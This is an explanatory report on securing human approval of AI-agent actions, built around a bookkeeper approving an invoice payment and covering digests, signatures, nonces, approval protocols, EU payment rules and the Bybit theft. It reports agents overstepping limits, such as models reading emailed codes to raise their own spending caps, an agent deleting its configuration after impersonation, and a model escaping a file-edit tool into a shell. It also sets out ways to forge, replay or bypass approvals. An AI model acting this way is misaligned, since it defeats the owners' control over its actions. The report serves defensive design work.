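# Human authorisation when the interface, the automation and the executor are untrusted

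## What is a human-authorisation protocol, and what does it normally trust?

A human-authorisation protocol is a set of rules that requires a person to approve a consequential action before a computer system carries it out. The rules specify what the person sees, how the decision reaches the system that acts, and what that system must check before acting. Banks use such rules for payments, and cryptocurrency wallets use them for transfers. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and takes actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and their makers have more recently added approval steps too.

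No common standard governs those steps yet. Schrock (2026), in *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, observes that the record formats now being developed for agent actions include a place for "the human authorization" but do not define what it means. Schrock has an interest here because his company promotes its own format, and the document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the internet's standards body without its endorsement. The gap still matters, because "approved" in an agent's log can mean that someone signed a statement about one payment or that someone clicked a button with no details beside it.

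### The parts, and an invoice

A request passes through five parts. The automation is the software, often an AI agent, that proposes the action. The approval interface is the screen or channel that shows the action and collects the decision. The approver is the person who permits or refuses the action. The executor is the system that carries it out, and the protected resource is what the action changes, such as a bank balance or a database.

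Suppose a small firm has given an AI agent access to its inbox and its payment service. The agent finds an invoice for £4,200 from a regular supplier, Northfield Paper, and prepares to pay it. The firm requires its bookkeeper to approve every payment. The agent is the automation, a dialog in its chat window is the approval interface, the bookkeeper is the approver, the payment service is the executor, and the firm's bank account is the protected resource. Most software separates these roles less clearly than this list does. In this example, the same program proposes the payment and draws the dialog used to approve it.

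### What an ordinary click takes for granted

To make the payment, the agent produces two pieces of text. One is a tool call, a structured request to the payment service that contains the payee's name, the account number, the amount and a reference. The other is a question for the bookkeeper: "Pay £4,200 to Northfield Paper for invoice 1187?" The same model writes both, and in a simple design nothing compares them. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) write that the user "approves a description rather than the call". The flow therefore depends on the description being accurate. It can be inaccurate without any attacker, if the model misreads a digit of the account number, or because a forged invoice contains text that steers the model.

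The dialog then appears in the chat window. The flow relies on the window showing the whole question, unaltered, and on the answer coming from the bookkeeper. Kodathala and colleagues point out that if the question is "reply yes to continue" in the agent's own chat, anyone who can post in that chat can answer it. Moving the question to the bookkeeper's phone protects the answer, but not the text of the question if the agent still writes it.

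Once the bookkeeper clicks, the interface tells the payment service to proceed or lets the agent's tool call go ahead. The click itself moves no money, so the remaining assumption is that the executor waits for it, pays the order the bookkeeper saw, pays it only once, and pays nothing after a refusal. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a preprint from a security company, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) separate five stages that system descriptions often treat as one. Someone proposes a request, someone approves it, an actor issues a command, the command reaches a boundary that can accept or refuse it, and the protected change happens or does not. An approved payment can therefore fail at the boundary, and an unapproved one can succeed by another route, such as a maintenance console, in which case the approval software would have no record of it.

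Even the evidence that someone approved an action depends on trust. Schrock writes in *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) that human approval is typically a click in a workflow tool, which the operator of the approval system records in a database it can alter. If the bookkeeper later denies having approved a payment, the firm's main evidence is a log controlled by one party to the dispute.

### How common approval prompts are

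*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen (71%) used runtime approval, a prompt that pauses the agent until a person decides. Only limits on the files, tools or networks an agent may touch were more common, in 16 systems, while 14 had written policies. Two categories, trust labels on data and automatic comparison of each action with the user's request, appeared only in academic work.

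The figure of 15 needs some care because it rests on a single count. Kodathala and colleagues cite it too, but they take it from this survey. The survey's appendix repeats the number, but its product-by-product table of approval features names only thirteen systems. The survey is a position paper in favour of human participation, based on public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. The broad finding still holds, but the count measures how many products offer an approval step and provides little evidence of how often people leave it switched on.

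The content of the prompts is more worrying than the number of products that have them. Wang and colleagues report that, by default, ChatGPT's actions feature and the agent product Manus show "Allow this action?" without context. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows the raw text of a command and the line-by-line changes in a file edit. With the first kind of prompt, the bookkeeper would approve Northfield's invoice without seeing a payee or an amount. The raw tool call would at least include the account number, which would help a bookkeeper who knows Northfield's number or looks it up.

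The same survey found that users can often tell a product to remember their answer. "Always allow" is the most common way that production systems reduce excessive prompts, and each click permanently expands what the agent may do without asking. Other products confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine, and prompt only when an action would leave it. Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A sandbox helps the bookkeeper less, because a payment has to leave it to have any effect.

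### Who approved, and what they approved

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authentication, which verifies the identity of the person making a request, from authorisation, which grants access to something. A strong login therefore doesn't guarantee a strong approval. A fingerprint reader on the bookkeeper's phone authenticates the bookkeeper, but the fingerprint is the same whether the payment is £4,200 to Northfield or £42,000 to a stranger. Similarly, a one-time code may prove that the right person is present, but nothing in it refers to a particular payment.

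An agent can also ask a specific enough question without establishing who is answering. Kodathala and colleagues retell a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which Shapira and colleagues (2026) tested agents by attacking them. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

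Saltzer and Schroeder called the approval step a "prescript", meaning a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. It gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed, and they saw its purpose as discouraging abuse. An ordinary confirmation dialog may well achieve that modest aim when the software is trustworthy, but stopping untrustworthy software takes more.

### Digests, signatures and nonces

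Designs that ask more of an approval mostly build on three cryptographic tools.

A digest is a short fingerprint of some data. The widely used function SHA-256 takes any sequence of bytes and returns 256 bits, which software usually writes as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest. Changing £4,200 to £4,201 in a payment order gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different order with the same digest. A digest therefore lets one system refer to an exact order without repeating it. It doesn't prove that anyone authorised the order, because anyone who has the order can compute its digest.

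A digital signature adds the authority. The signer holds a private key, which produces signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which can only check them. If the bookkeeper's phone signs the digest of the payment order, the payment service can verify the signature, and so can an auditor years later. A valid signature shows that somebody used that private key on that digest, but not what the bookkeeper saw at the time. Kodathala and colleagues stress this limitation in passkeys, the signing keys that phones and computers now use for logging in. The device signs the data it receives without displaying it, so the user sees whatever the web page shows.

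A nonce is a value that a system uses only once. Suppose the bookkeeper signs an approval for £4,200 to Northfield and a copy survives. The signature will still be valid next month, so malicious software could submit the copy to obtain a second payment. If every approval includes a fresh nonce and the checking system stores the nonces it has already accepted, it can reject the copy. Giving each approval an expiry time keeps the stored list short, because the system can delete a nonce once its approval has expired.

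HARP, a draft protocol for approving the actions of AI agents, combines the three. When the agent proposes an action, a component called the enforcer intercepts it, writes it in a standard form and computes the SHA-256 digest of that form. The approver reviews the action on a phone, and the phone signs a decision that contains the digest. Before releasing the action, the enforcer checks the signature, the expiry time, the reuse limits and its record of past approvals, and compares the digest in the decision with the one it computed. It must refuse the action if any check fails.

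This requires much less trust than an ordinary click. A false description from the agent no longer matters if the phone displays the action it signs, and a relay between the phone and the enforcer cannot forge a decision without the key. HARP lists deception through the screen among the threats it addresses and names the digest as the remedy, but it leaves requirements for the review screen out of scope. The digest helps only if the phone's software accurately displays the order behind it. A phone that displayed one order and signed another would still produce a valid decision. The draft acknowledges elsewhere that a compromised phone permits unauthorised approvals.

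### The parts that must not fail

Security engineers call the set of components on which a claim depends its trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means that a component's failure would break the claim, not that the component is reliable. For the ordinary click, the claim might be that no money leaves the firm's account unless the bookkeeper has approved that payment. The trusted computing base then includes nearly the whole system: the language model, the computer it runs on, the chat window, the payment service and everyone who can administer them.

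Letting the agent check its own permission would not shrink the list, because an agent can use its permission on behalf of someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from the 1970s involving a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the file that held the company's billing records, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority over that file that the user lacked, and it had no way to state on whose behalf it was using that authority. Similarly, an AI agent with access to a firm's bank account acts for the firm but also reads invoices written by outsiders, and a malicious invoice can cause it to use the firm's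 authority for an outsider's purposes.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies one object and grants access to it. The compiler would hold one token for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so it could not use its token for the statistics file when writing the debugging output. An approval that names one exact payment and permits only that payment works in much the same way.

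Some mechanism must still examine the token, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the requirements for such a mechanism. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the study's panel assumed that some users would write hostile programs. The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what is allowed. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every attempt, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

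The last requirement ruled out the supervisor program of one commercial operating system of the day. The system suspended its memory checks while the supervisor was running. Anderson considered the defence that the supervisor was itself the checking mechanism, but rejected it because the supervisor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. A language model is a far worse candidate for the checking mechanism, because no known method can test its behaviour on every input. This is a strong reason to keep the final check out of the agent, and one motive for placing a small separate component, an executor proxy, in front of the payment service.

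Saltzer and Schroeder called the second requirement complete mediation, a name still used today: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For the firm, it also covers the payment service's web console and any old script that still contains a working password. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. By that standard an "always allow" button is a liability, because it could let the agent pay a different account on the strength of the bookkeeper's decision about Northfield.

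This older work is of limited help with approvals because Anderson assumed that the system had positively identified every user and that other measures protected the terminals and the communication between user and computer. Anderson left those matters outside the reference monitor, believing existing technology could handle them. For an approval, the problem lies in this link between person and machine. A flawless monitor in front of the payment service could verify the signature, the digest and the nonce and still release £4,200 to a stranger's account, because the bookkeeper's phone had signed the stranger's order while the screen above the button showed the name Northfield Paper.

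## What can an attacker do if all three parts are untrusted?

In that example, a false screen was enough to misdirect the payment even though the monitor worked correctly. A stricter analysis assumes that the approval interface, the agent and the payment service may all be dishonest, alone or together. Security engineers call such parts untrusted, meaning that they may behave in any way, so no security claim can depend on their honesty.

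In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption that all three parts are untrusted for any computer that runs an agent, even a bookkeeper's laptop, because planted text or a badly aligned model can turn the agent against its user, and because agents have already broken through the limits set for them. They cite early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in one case used a tool meant only for editing files to write into a command shell, letting the model run any code. An agent that can take over the machine can also falsify what the machine displays.

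### What each part can do to the invoice

A compromised approval interface can show the bookkeeper an order for Northfield and submit one for a stranger. It can also report an approval when the bookkeeper clicked "refuse" or when nobody clicked. Faking the click takes little skill if the dialog runs on the agent's own computer. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that the approval is then just a signal from one program to another. An agent with command-line access could start a background program in advance to send the signal while the agent is paused. If the agent can edit the dialog's configuration files, it may be able to switch the dialog off. A phone app is not automatically safer, because agents that operate phones commonly use the accessibility service, which can read the text in other apps' windows and tap their buttons.

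Dishonest automation can attack without controlling the screen. Kodathala and colleagues assume that the agent chooses every tool call and every word of its description. It could describe the stranger's account as Northfield's. It could get the correct order approved and then change the account number before the order runs (substitution), or submit the approved order again next week (replay). If the firm waived approval for payments below £1,000, the agent could send the full £4,200 as five payments of £840 without triggering a prompt. It could also send so many requests that the bookkeeper eventually approves a bad one to clear the queue.

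A dishonest executor can pay without any approval, pay a different account, pay twice, or pay nothing and still return a confirmation. Giving the bookkeeper better information doesn't help, because even if the screen is accurate and the signature is valid, the executor can do something else with the order, and the confirmation is only the executor's own report.

Many designs also have a relay, a server that carries messages between the checking component and the approver's phone. HARP treats its relay as hostile. The relay cannot forge or alter a signed decision, but it can delay, reorder or drop messages and see who is exchanging them. If the system fails closed, meaning it refuses a payment whenever it cannot complete a check, a dropped approval only leaves Northfield waiting for its money. Reordering can do more damage. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a correction to Northfield's stored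 account details and then a payment that refers to those details. If the payment arrives first, the money goes to the old account, even though the bookkeeper approved both actions. Breckenridge and colleagues recognise this risk but leave the application to handle it.

An attacker who controls all three parts can use each one to hide what the others do. The agent writes an order to pay the stranger, the screen shows Northfield as the payee, and the payment service pays the stranger but reports a payment to Northfield. The bookkeeper's memory, the agent's log and the service's confirmation all agree, so the firm may not discover the fraud until Northfield sends a payment reminder.

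### What the agent can reach

Kodathala and colleagues start from what the attacker controls, because a list of attacks is never certain to be complete. Their agent, *A*, includes the language model, the text it is working from, its tools, the software that runs it and the computer underneath. Reach(*A*) is the set of positions that *A* controls, which includes the agent's memory, every tool it can call, every surface it can read or write, its host computer and any credential stored there. For the firm, this means the inbox, the chat window, the laptop and its saved passwords. The bookkeeper's phone is outside the set only while the agent cannot operate it.

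What the bookkeeper approves is an effect descriptor, written Δ, which is a structured record of the action. It holds the tool, the arguments and details such as the session and the time, and it excludes the agent's explanation. An approval mechanism shows the user some presentation of Δ, collects a response and checks whether that response permits the action. Kodathala and colleagues then name six ways in which an attacker who controls exactly Reach(*A*) might defeat the mechanism:

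- The approval is readable if the attacker can observe or reconstruct a valid response, such as a one-time code that arrives in the inbox the agent manages.
- It is forgeable if the attacker can compute a valid response without the user. An approval stored as a yes/no flag that the agent's own program can set is an easy case.
- It is answerable if the response travels through a channel in Reach(*A*), such as a "yes" typed in the agent's chat.
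- It is overlayable if the attacker can influence the display in some way other than through Δ, outside an area clearly marked as untrusted. The agent might place the words "verified supplier" beside the stranger's account number.
- It is substitutable if a response given for Δ lets a different action, Δ′, run.
- It is replayable if one response causes two payments, or a payment in another session.

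Any one of these weaknesses makes the mechanism "single-factor with respect to the agent", because whoever controls the agent can also defeat the approval. Agents have exploited readable codes in practice. When Breckenridge and colleagues gave ten models access to a user's email and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a spending cap, nine read the emailed code and raised their own cap at least once. Answerable channels have also failed. In a case that Kodathala and colleagues retell from *Agents of Chaos*, an outsider changed a chat display name to the owner's and opened a private channel. The agent accepted the outsider as its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted an email but checked it by asking the owner's chat account, which might also have been compromised.

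The formal goal is that, for an honest user and any attacker with realistic computing power who controls Reach(*A*), there is only a negligible chance that an action runs unless the user approved it or a standing permission that covers it. Where a credential is kept matters more than its type. A signing key on the bookkeeper's phone can meet this goal, but the same kind of key on the agent's laptop gives no independence from the agent.

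Kodathala and colleagues break the goal into seven properties, which apply to the invoice as follows.

- P1, agent independence: nothing in Reach(*A*) can read, forge, answer, overlay or replay the approval. Full control of the laptop still doesn't produce the bookkeeper's "yes".
- P2, effect binding: the action that runs has the same digest as the approved action, and the user's signature covers that digest. If the agent changes one digit of Northfield's account number, the approval no longer fits.
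- P3, freshness and single use: each approval has a nonce and an expiry time and permits at most one execution. The system marks the approval as used in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both spend it.
- P4, trusted rendering: trusted code computes the display from Δ, apart from one area labelled as the agent's explanation, and different actions always look different. Two payees called "Northfield Paper" with different accounts must not produce the same screen.
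- P5, non-repudiation: anyone with the public key can verify that the bookkeeper's device signed this order. An auditor doesn't have to rely on a database that the firm can edit.
- P6, scope integrity: a standing permission covers only actions that match what the user approved, except in fields that the permission explicitly frees within a limit. Permission to pay Northfield up to £5,000 three times this month cannot pay anyone else.
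- P7, flood resistance: the system limits the rate of requests and the number waiting, merges duplicates and locks out a requester after repeated refusals.

P7 is weaker than the others because limits only reduce the number of chances an attacker gets. A tired bookkeeper can still approve a bad request that gets past them.

A payment can satisfy all seven properties and still be a mistake. If a forged invoice lists the stranger's account number and the phone displays that number accurately, the bookkeeper may approve the payment in good faith. Kodathala and colleagues accept this limit and describe independence as necessary but not sufficient.

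The model treats the agent and everything in Reach(*A*) as untrusted, and the user's phone and a separate gateway as trusted. It doesn't specify whether the executor, the payment service behind the gateway, is trusted. The properties therefore cover a dishonest agent and a dishonest interface on the agent's computer, but not a payment service that receives the correct order and pays somebody else.

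### What three designs still trust

The designs in the table below all treat the agent as untrusted, but they differ in which other parts they trust. HARP relies on the approver's phone and a local enforcer. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a mediator that observes the real action, displays it and ties the approval to it. ASU, the reference design of Kodathala and colleagues, places the check in a gateway on a separate computer.

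| | HARP | Weng's mediator | ASU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Untrusted | Untrusted, including everything it draws on screen | Untrusted |
| Agent's computer | Its operating system must be sound | Its sandbox must be sound | Untrusted |
| Display and answer | Phone, trusted | Separate channel, trusted | Phone, and the approval page that the gateway serves to it, trusted |
| Component that checks | Local enforcer, trusted | Mediator process and its interception of actions, trusted | Gateway host, trusted |
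| Relay | Untrusted | None described | None between gateway and phone |
| Outside the claim | Compromised phone, enforcer or operating system; insiders with valid keys | Sandbox escapes through the operating system's core; misunderstanding by the approver | Compromised phone; routes around the gateway; harm that the approver knowingly accepts |

HARP's weakest assumption is about where the enforcer, the program that checks signatures, runs. HARP's *How It Works* describes it as an extension of a desktop code editor (IDE). The signing key is on the phone, so HARP's *Security* is right that "even a fully compromised IDE cannot sign approvals". But if the enforcer runs inside the editor, an attacker who controls the editor can bypass the signature check without signing anything. HARP's own threat model lists silent execution of malicious actions as a consequence of a compromised enforcer. It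 recommends code signing and process separation, but treats local privilege escalation as outside the protocol's scope.

Weng assumes that the attacker may know the whole design and its source code but does not control the mediator, the interception of actions or the channel that shows and collects approvals. Weng's prototype implements the analysis of actions and the link between approval and execution. It doesn't implement the interception or the protected channel, which are the parts an attacker on the same machine would target. Weng says the channel is weakest in a plain terminal on a shared machine and strongest when it runs outside that machine.

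ASU assumes the least about the agent's computer, but it requires a second machine and a phone. Its formal proofs also depend on three conditions. The bookkeeper must decide from the trusted fields, not the agent's explanation. Only the genuine holder of a phone may register an employee's first key, since otherwise the agent could register its own key for an employee who has none and approve its own payments. The approval page must also show the same order that it gives the phone to sign. Kodathala and colleagues removed each condition in turn from their formal model, and the protocol-checking program Tamarin found the expected attack every time.

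The trusted code can be fairly small, which makes it easier to test completely, as Anderson requires. ASU's gateway has about 5,600 lines of Python and Weng's partial prototype has about 500. Neither figure includes the operating system, which must also work correctly.

### Why some trust has to remain

Breckenridge and colleagues proved that the computer, the person and the service are not enough on their own to secure approvals, so no protocol can avoid these difficulties by doing without a trusted component. They adapted their method from *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015), which identifies the arrangements of channels that let a person communicate securely with a server through a compromised computer.

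In this setting, every message between the bookkeeper and the payment service passes through the compromised computer. To be useful and safe, a protocol must accept genuine approvals and never accept an order the bookkeeper didn't approve. The computer has access to everything the bookkeeper sees and to the procedure the bookkeeper follows, so it can work out the reply that would signal approval. It sends that reply for the stranger's order while the bookkeeper refuses. The service receives exactly what a genuine approval would have produced, so it must either pay the stranger or apply rules that also reject genuine approvals.

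The proof holds even if the bookkeeper could compute digital signatures mentally, because the computer could replace the bookkeeper's public key with its own at registration. The proof assumes that the parties start with no shared secret. They could agree on one in person at a bank branch, but the branch would then be a trusted part.

Adding a trusted device helps only if it has a dependable link to both the approver and the service. The service must be able to verify that a signing key belongs to the device, or the compromised computer can present its own key. Some devices solve this with attestation, a statement that traces back to the manufacturer and certifies where the key was generated. If the approver might collude with the agent, the service must also be able to verify that nobody can copy the key out of the device. Otherwise, a bookkeeper could give the agent the key to avoid approving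 payments, and later blame the agent for any bad payment.

A person relies on the display to know what a button press will approve. A security key with a genuine button but no screen has the same weakness as a passkey. It signs whatever order the laptop sends, even if the laptop shows a different one. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore classify a trusted button with an untrusted display as an insecure channel, no better than an ordinary click.

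Their analysis allows two ways to do without a trusted display, so the rule holds strictly only for a plain yes or no. If the device has a trusted keypad, the bookkeeper can type the whole order into it, and the device signs what the bookkeeper typed. A bookkeeper who copies the account number from the laptop's screen will still type the stranger's number, so the correct number must come from elsewhere, such as an old paper invoice. The other way uses a screen that the attacker can imitate but cannot read. The device shows the order with a fresh code, and the bookkeeper returns both. A fake request fails because its code matches nothing that the device issued. Both methods still require trust, either in the keypad or in the privacy of the screen.

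Treating a phone as a single "trusted device" means trusting more than the approval app. Countersign, an approval app built by Breckenridge and colleagues, relies on the phone's operating system to keep other apps from tampering with the approval screen. On an iPhone, the service cannot verify whether the owner or an attacker has removed the system's built-in restrictions. On both iPhones and Android phones, the evidence about the device ultimately depends on Apple or Google.

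Their proofs don't cover a dishonest executor, because they assume that the service carries out exactly the approved action. The argument for a trusted enforcement point is that, without one, a payment service that can move the firm's money can pay the stranger whether or not an approval exists. A missing signature would help the firm prove afterwards that the payment was unauthorised, but it would not stop the payment. Schrock's later draft describes much the same limit for its signed records: checking one offline doesn't establish that the action ran, and preventing reuse requires a live store of used approvals at the executor.

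An executor proxy can supply the missing restraint if it alone can release a payment, but then the proxy must not fail. HARP's introduction states this dependence for its enforcer (HE): "If execution can bypass HE, the model collapses". *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) identifies the same premise in another system, APEX, whose authorisation result holds only if every external effect passes through its enforcement wrapper.

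### Spreading trust over devices and signers

A design can avoid relying completely on one device by using two. *Decryptable to Your Eyes* (2011) describes three login and banking protocols that use a smartphone. One tolerates the compromise of either the computer or the phone, but not both. The other two require an uncompromised phone, and all three assume a secure server. *Securing Interactive Sessions Using Mobile Device through Visual Channel and Visual Inspection* (2010) gives the phone no direct link to the server, partly because a phone with an internet connection during the transaction could coordinate an attack with the computer. Approval apps like HARP's need a network connection to receive requests, so they lack that protection.

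How much protection a second device adds depends on whether it belongs to a separate trust domain, which is a set of components that one compromise or one administrator can control together. Suppose each device had a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If those chances were independent, the chance of both being compromised that year would be 0.01%. If one administrator manages both devices, or one malicious update can reach both, the chance could be close to 1%.

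Additional human signers help if they can independently check what they are signing. A firm could require two of its three managers to approve any payment above £10,000, so that one stolen phone would not be enough to authorise it. But if all three managers view the order on a page from the same server, a dishonest server can show them the same false order and collect genuine signatures for another. Each phone would need to display the order from the data it signs, without relying on that server.

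The number of signatures required also matters more than the number of people asked. HARP's relay can send a request to several eligible approvers, but it accepts one decision as final. This lets a payment go ahead when one approver is away, but it also lets a thief with any one of the eligible phones approve the payment, so each additional approver gives an attacker another target.

Firms can also divide the enforcement point, for example by requiring releases from two gateways run by different companies. A single corrupted gateway could then no longer send money to a stranger. But the component that finally moves the money must still check for both releases and refuse the order if either is missing. If that component is corrupted, it can skip the check, so requiring a second release adds no protection against it.

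## How have banks and cryptocurrency users dealt with false approval screens?

In the Northfield example, the phone displayed one order and signed another. Cryptographers call the missing property "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS), meaning that the content on the signer's screen must match the content that the signature covers. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase in work on legally binding signatures for European projects. European payment law now includes a limited version of this property, and makers of cryptocurrency wallets have designed devices to provide it.

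### Why a valid signature doesn't show what the signer saw

In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the slogan "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) "intrinsically wrong", because people see only one possible representation of the signed bits, never the bits themselves. A program must interpret the bytes of a payment order to show a name and an account number, and another program may interpret them differently.

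In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) worry mainly about the computer that interprets the document. They consider signing on a general-purpose computer untrustworthy in principle because its integrity is so hard to assess. They also point out that a faulty machine can make someone liable for a document they never agreed to, or release them from one they did. If the bookkeeper denies having approved the stranger's order, the signature alone can't show whether the denial is true.

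Their own method for ensuring WYSIWYS works directly only on documents in ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. More elaborate formatting would first need a language that defines the layout exactly. The method can therefore handle a payment order directly, but not a contract with fonts, images and form fields, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to exploit such features.

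In *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002) examined documents whose visible contents can change without invalidating the signature. For example, an embedded macro or script can alter the text when somebody opens the file later. PDF viewers now warn about this, but in *Shadow Attacks*, Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021) achieved the same result without a script.

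Suppose a dishonest colleague prepares a PDF payment instruction for the bookkeeper to sign. The visible page gives Northfield's account number, but the file also contains the stranger's, hidden from view. The bookkeeper reads the page and signs the file. The colleague then adds an incremental update, a standard PDF feature that appends changes to the end of a file without altering the earlier bytes. The update reveals the stranger's account number to anyone who opens the file, and the signature still verifies because the bytes it covers haven't changed. Mainka and colleagues tested 29 PDF viewers and found 16 vulnerable, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader.

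Viewers can't simply reject every addition to a signed file, because a second person's signature on a contract is also an addition. After attacks in 2019, vendors made lists of dangerous changes, but the later shadow attacks used only changes that viewers treated as harmless. Signed Word files have similar problems. *Every Signature is Broken* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2023) reports weaknesses that Microsoft acknowledged, and counts seven attacks that change the displayed content while the signature stays valid.

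These are laboratory attacks, so we can't tell from them how often anyone has used them for fraud. But they show that an accurate screen isn't always enough. In the PDF case, the bookkeeper's viewer correctly displayed the file as it stood at the time, but the file had a second reading that the bookkeeper had no way to see.

### The European rule on payments

A bank payment has few fields, which makes it easier to specify what the payer must see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out a requirement called dynamic linking. When a customer approves a remote electronic payment, the bank must normally check at least two of something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. The check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. Under Article 5, the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and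 the payee. The code must be specific to the original amount and payee, and any change to either must invalidate it. The FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* sets the same requirement for the UK, in the same wording.

For the Northfield invoice, a bank could compute the code from £4,200, Northfield's account number and a secret key. If the agent later changed the amount to £42,000 or swapped in the stranger's account, the bank would recompute the code, find a mismatch and refuse the payment. The European Commission deliberately left the choice of technology open and gives one-time passwords and digital signatures as examples. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

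The regulation also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information they display to the payer throughout the process. Where a customer approves payments on a multi-purpose device such as a phone, the bank must use separated secure execution environments and have ways to ensure that nobody has altered the software or the device. These legal requirements don't themselves secure the display, and malware that completely controls a phone can still make it display false information.

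Article 5 ties the code to only two fields, so the code doesn't have to cover the reference "invoice 1187", the payment date or the account that the money leaves. An agent could therefore draw the money from the firm's payroll account, or change the reference so that Northfield fails to match the payment to the invoice and asks to be paid again. A bank can protect these fields too, but the payer also needs to see them. One of Kodathala and colleagues' comparison designs fixed every detail of an action but showed the approver only the payee and the amount. Nobody could change the other details after approval, but an attacker could choose them beforehand without the approver seeing them.

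The term "payee" is also open to interpretation. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* records a question about whether the code could cover only a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. If a code covered only the last four digits of the account number, Northfield's code would also match about one in every 10,000 other accounts.

Protection is weaker still for payments approved together in a batch, where the code has to be specific to the total and the specified payees. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. Suppose the bookkeeper approves £4,200 for Northfield and £300 for a courier in one batch. Swapping the amounts leaves the total and both payees the same, so on the wording of the rule the code could remain valid while the courier receives £3,900 too much.

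The bank may also skip the procedure for some payments, such as those to payees on the firm's list of trusted beneficiaries. Northfield, as a regular supplier, could be on that list. The bank must run the full procedure whenever the payer creates or amends the list, so an agent couldn't quietly add the stranger. Remote payments of up to €30 can also go through without the procedure, until they pass a limit of €100 in total or five payments since the last full check. That limit would soon stop an agent that tried to split a large invoice into small payments. Regulators may also exempt dedicated corporate payment systems that they consider at least as secure, so the firm's own payment service may not have to follow Article 5.

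### Whether people notice a changed number

Dynamic linking depends on the payer noticing when the details are wrong. Banks commonly send the payer a text message with the payment details and a code. If malware on the computer has altered the account number, the message shows the altered number, and the attack fails if the payer spots it.

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) concluded that approval over a second channel stops some attacks but not other obvious ones. In *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), about 21% of users of the text-message method failed to notice that half the digits of the destination account had changed. When the attack changed one digit out of eight, it succeeded 61% of the time.

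The 61% probably overstates the danger for bank transfers, because a thief would need to control an account whose number differs from Northfield's by a single digit. The 21% is more worrying, because that attack takes much less luck. Cryptocurrency users are more exposed to lookalikes, since anyone can generate millions of addresses and keep one whose first and last characters match a familiar address.

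Alzomai and colleagues proposed having the phone make the comparison. It photographs the payment details on the computer's screen, converts the picture to text and compares it with the bank's message. By their analysis, a thief would have to compromise both the computer and the phone. In 60 attempts by 12 people, the phone read the details correctly 49 times, and a newer camera would presumably do better. The larger problem for AI agents is that the method relies on the customer having typed the order and checked it on the computer. If an agent filled in a stranger's account number from a forged invoice, the photograph and the bank's message would match.

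A second channel also doesn't help if the attacker controls it. In 2012, attackers used the Eurograbber malware to steal more than €36 million from 30,000 customers of European banks that sent payment details and codes by text message. The malware infected customers' phones as well as their computers, and intercepted the messages.

### The Bybit theft

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took roughly $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives this figure and attributes the theft to North Korea. Press reports give amounts of $1.4 billion or more, probably because they use different valuations of the stolen coins.

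The money was in a cold wallet, which exchanges keep apart from the systems they use for daily business. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, controlled the wallet and released funds only after several people had signed. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, Bybit required at least three signers. The signers viewed and signed each transaction on the website of Safe{Wallet}, a separate company's product. In this report's terms, Safe's website was the approval interface and the smart contract was the executor.

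The attackers targeted Safe's website. An interim report by the security firm Sygnia found that they had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet* (Richardson, 2025) quotes forensic findings that malicious code then appears to have replaced a harmless JavaScript file on Safe's site at 15:29:25 UTC on 19 February. The signers were therefore using the genuine website at its genuine address two days later, so checking the address bar would not have helped them.

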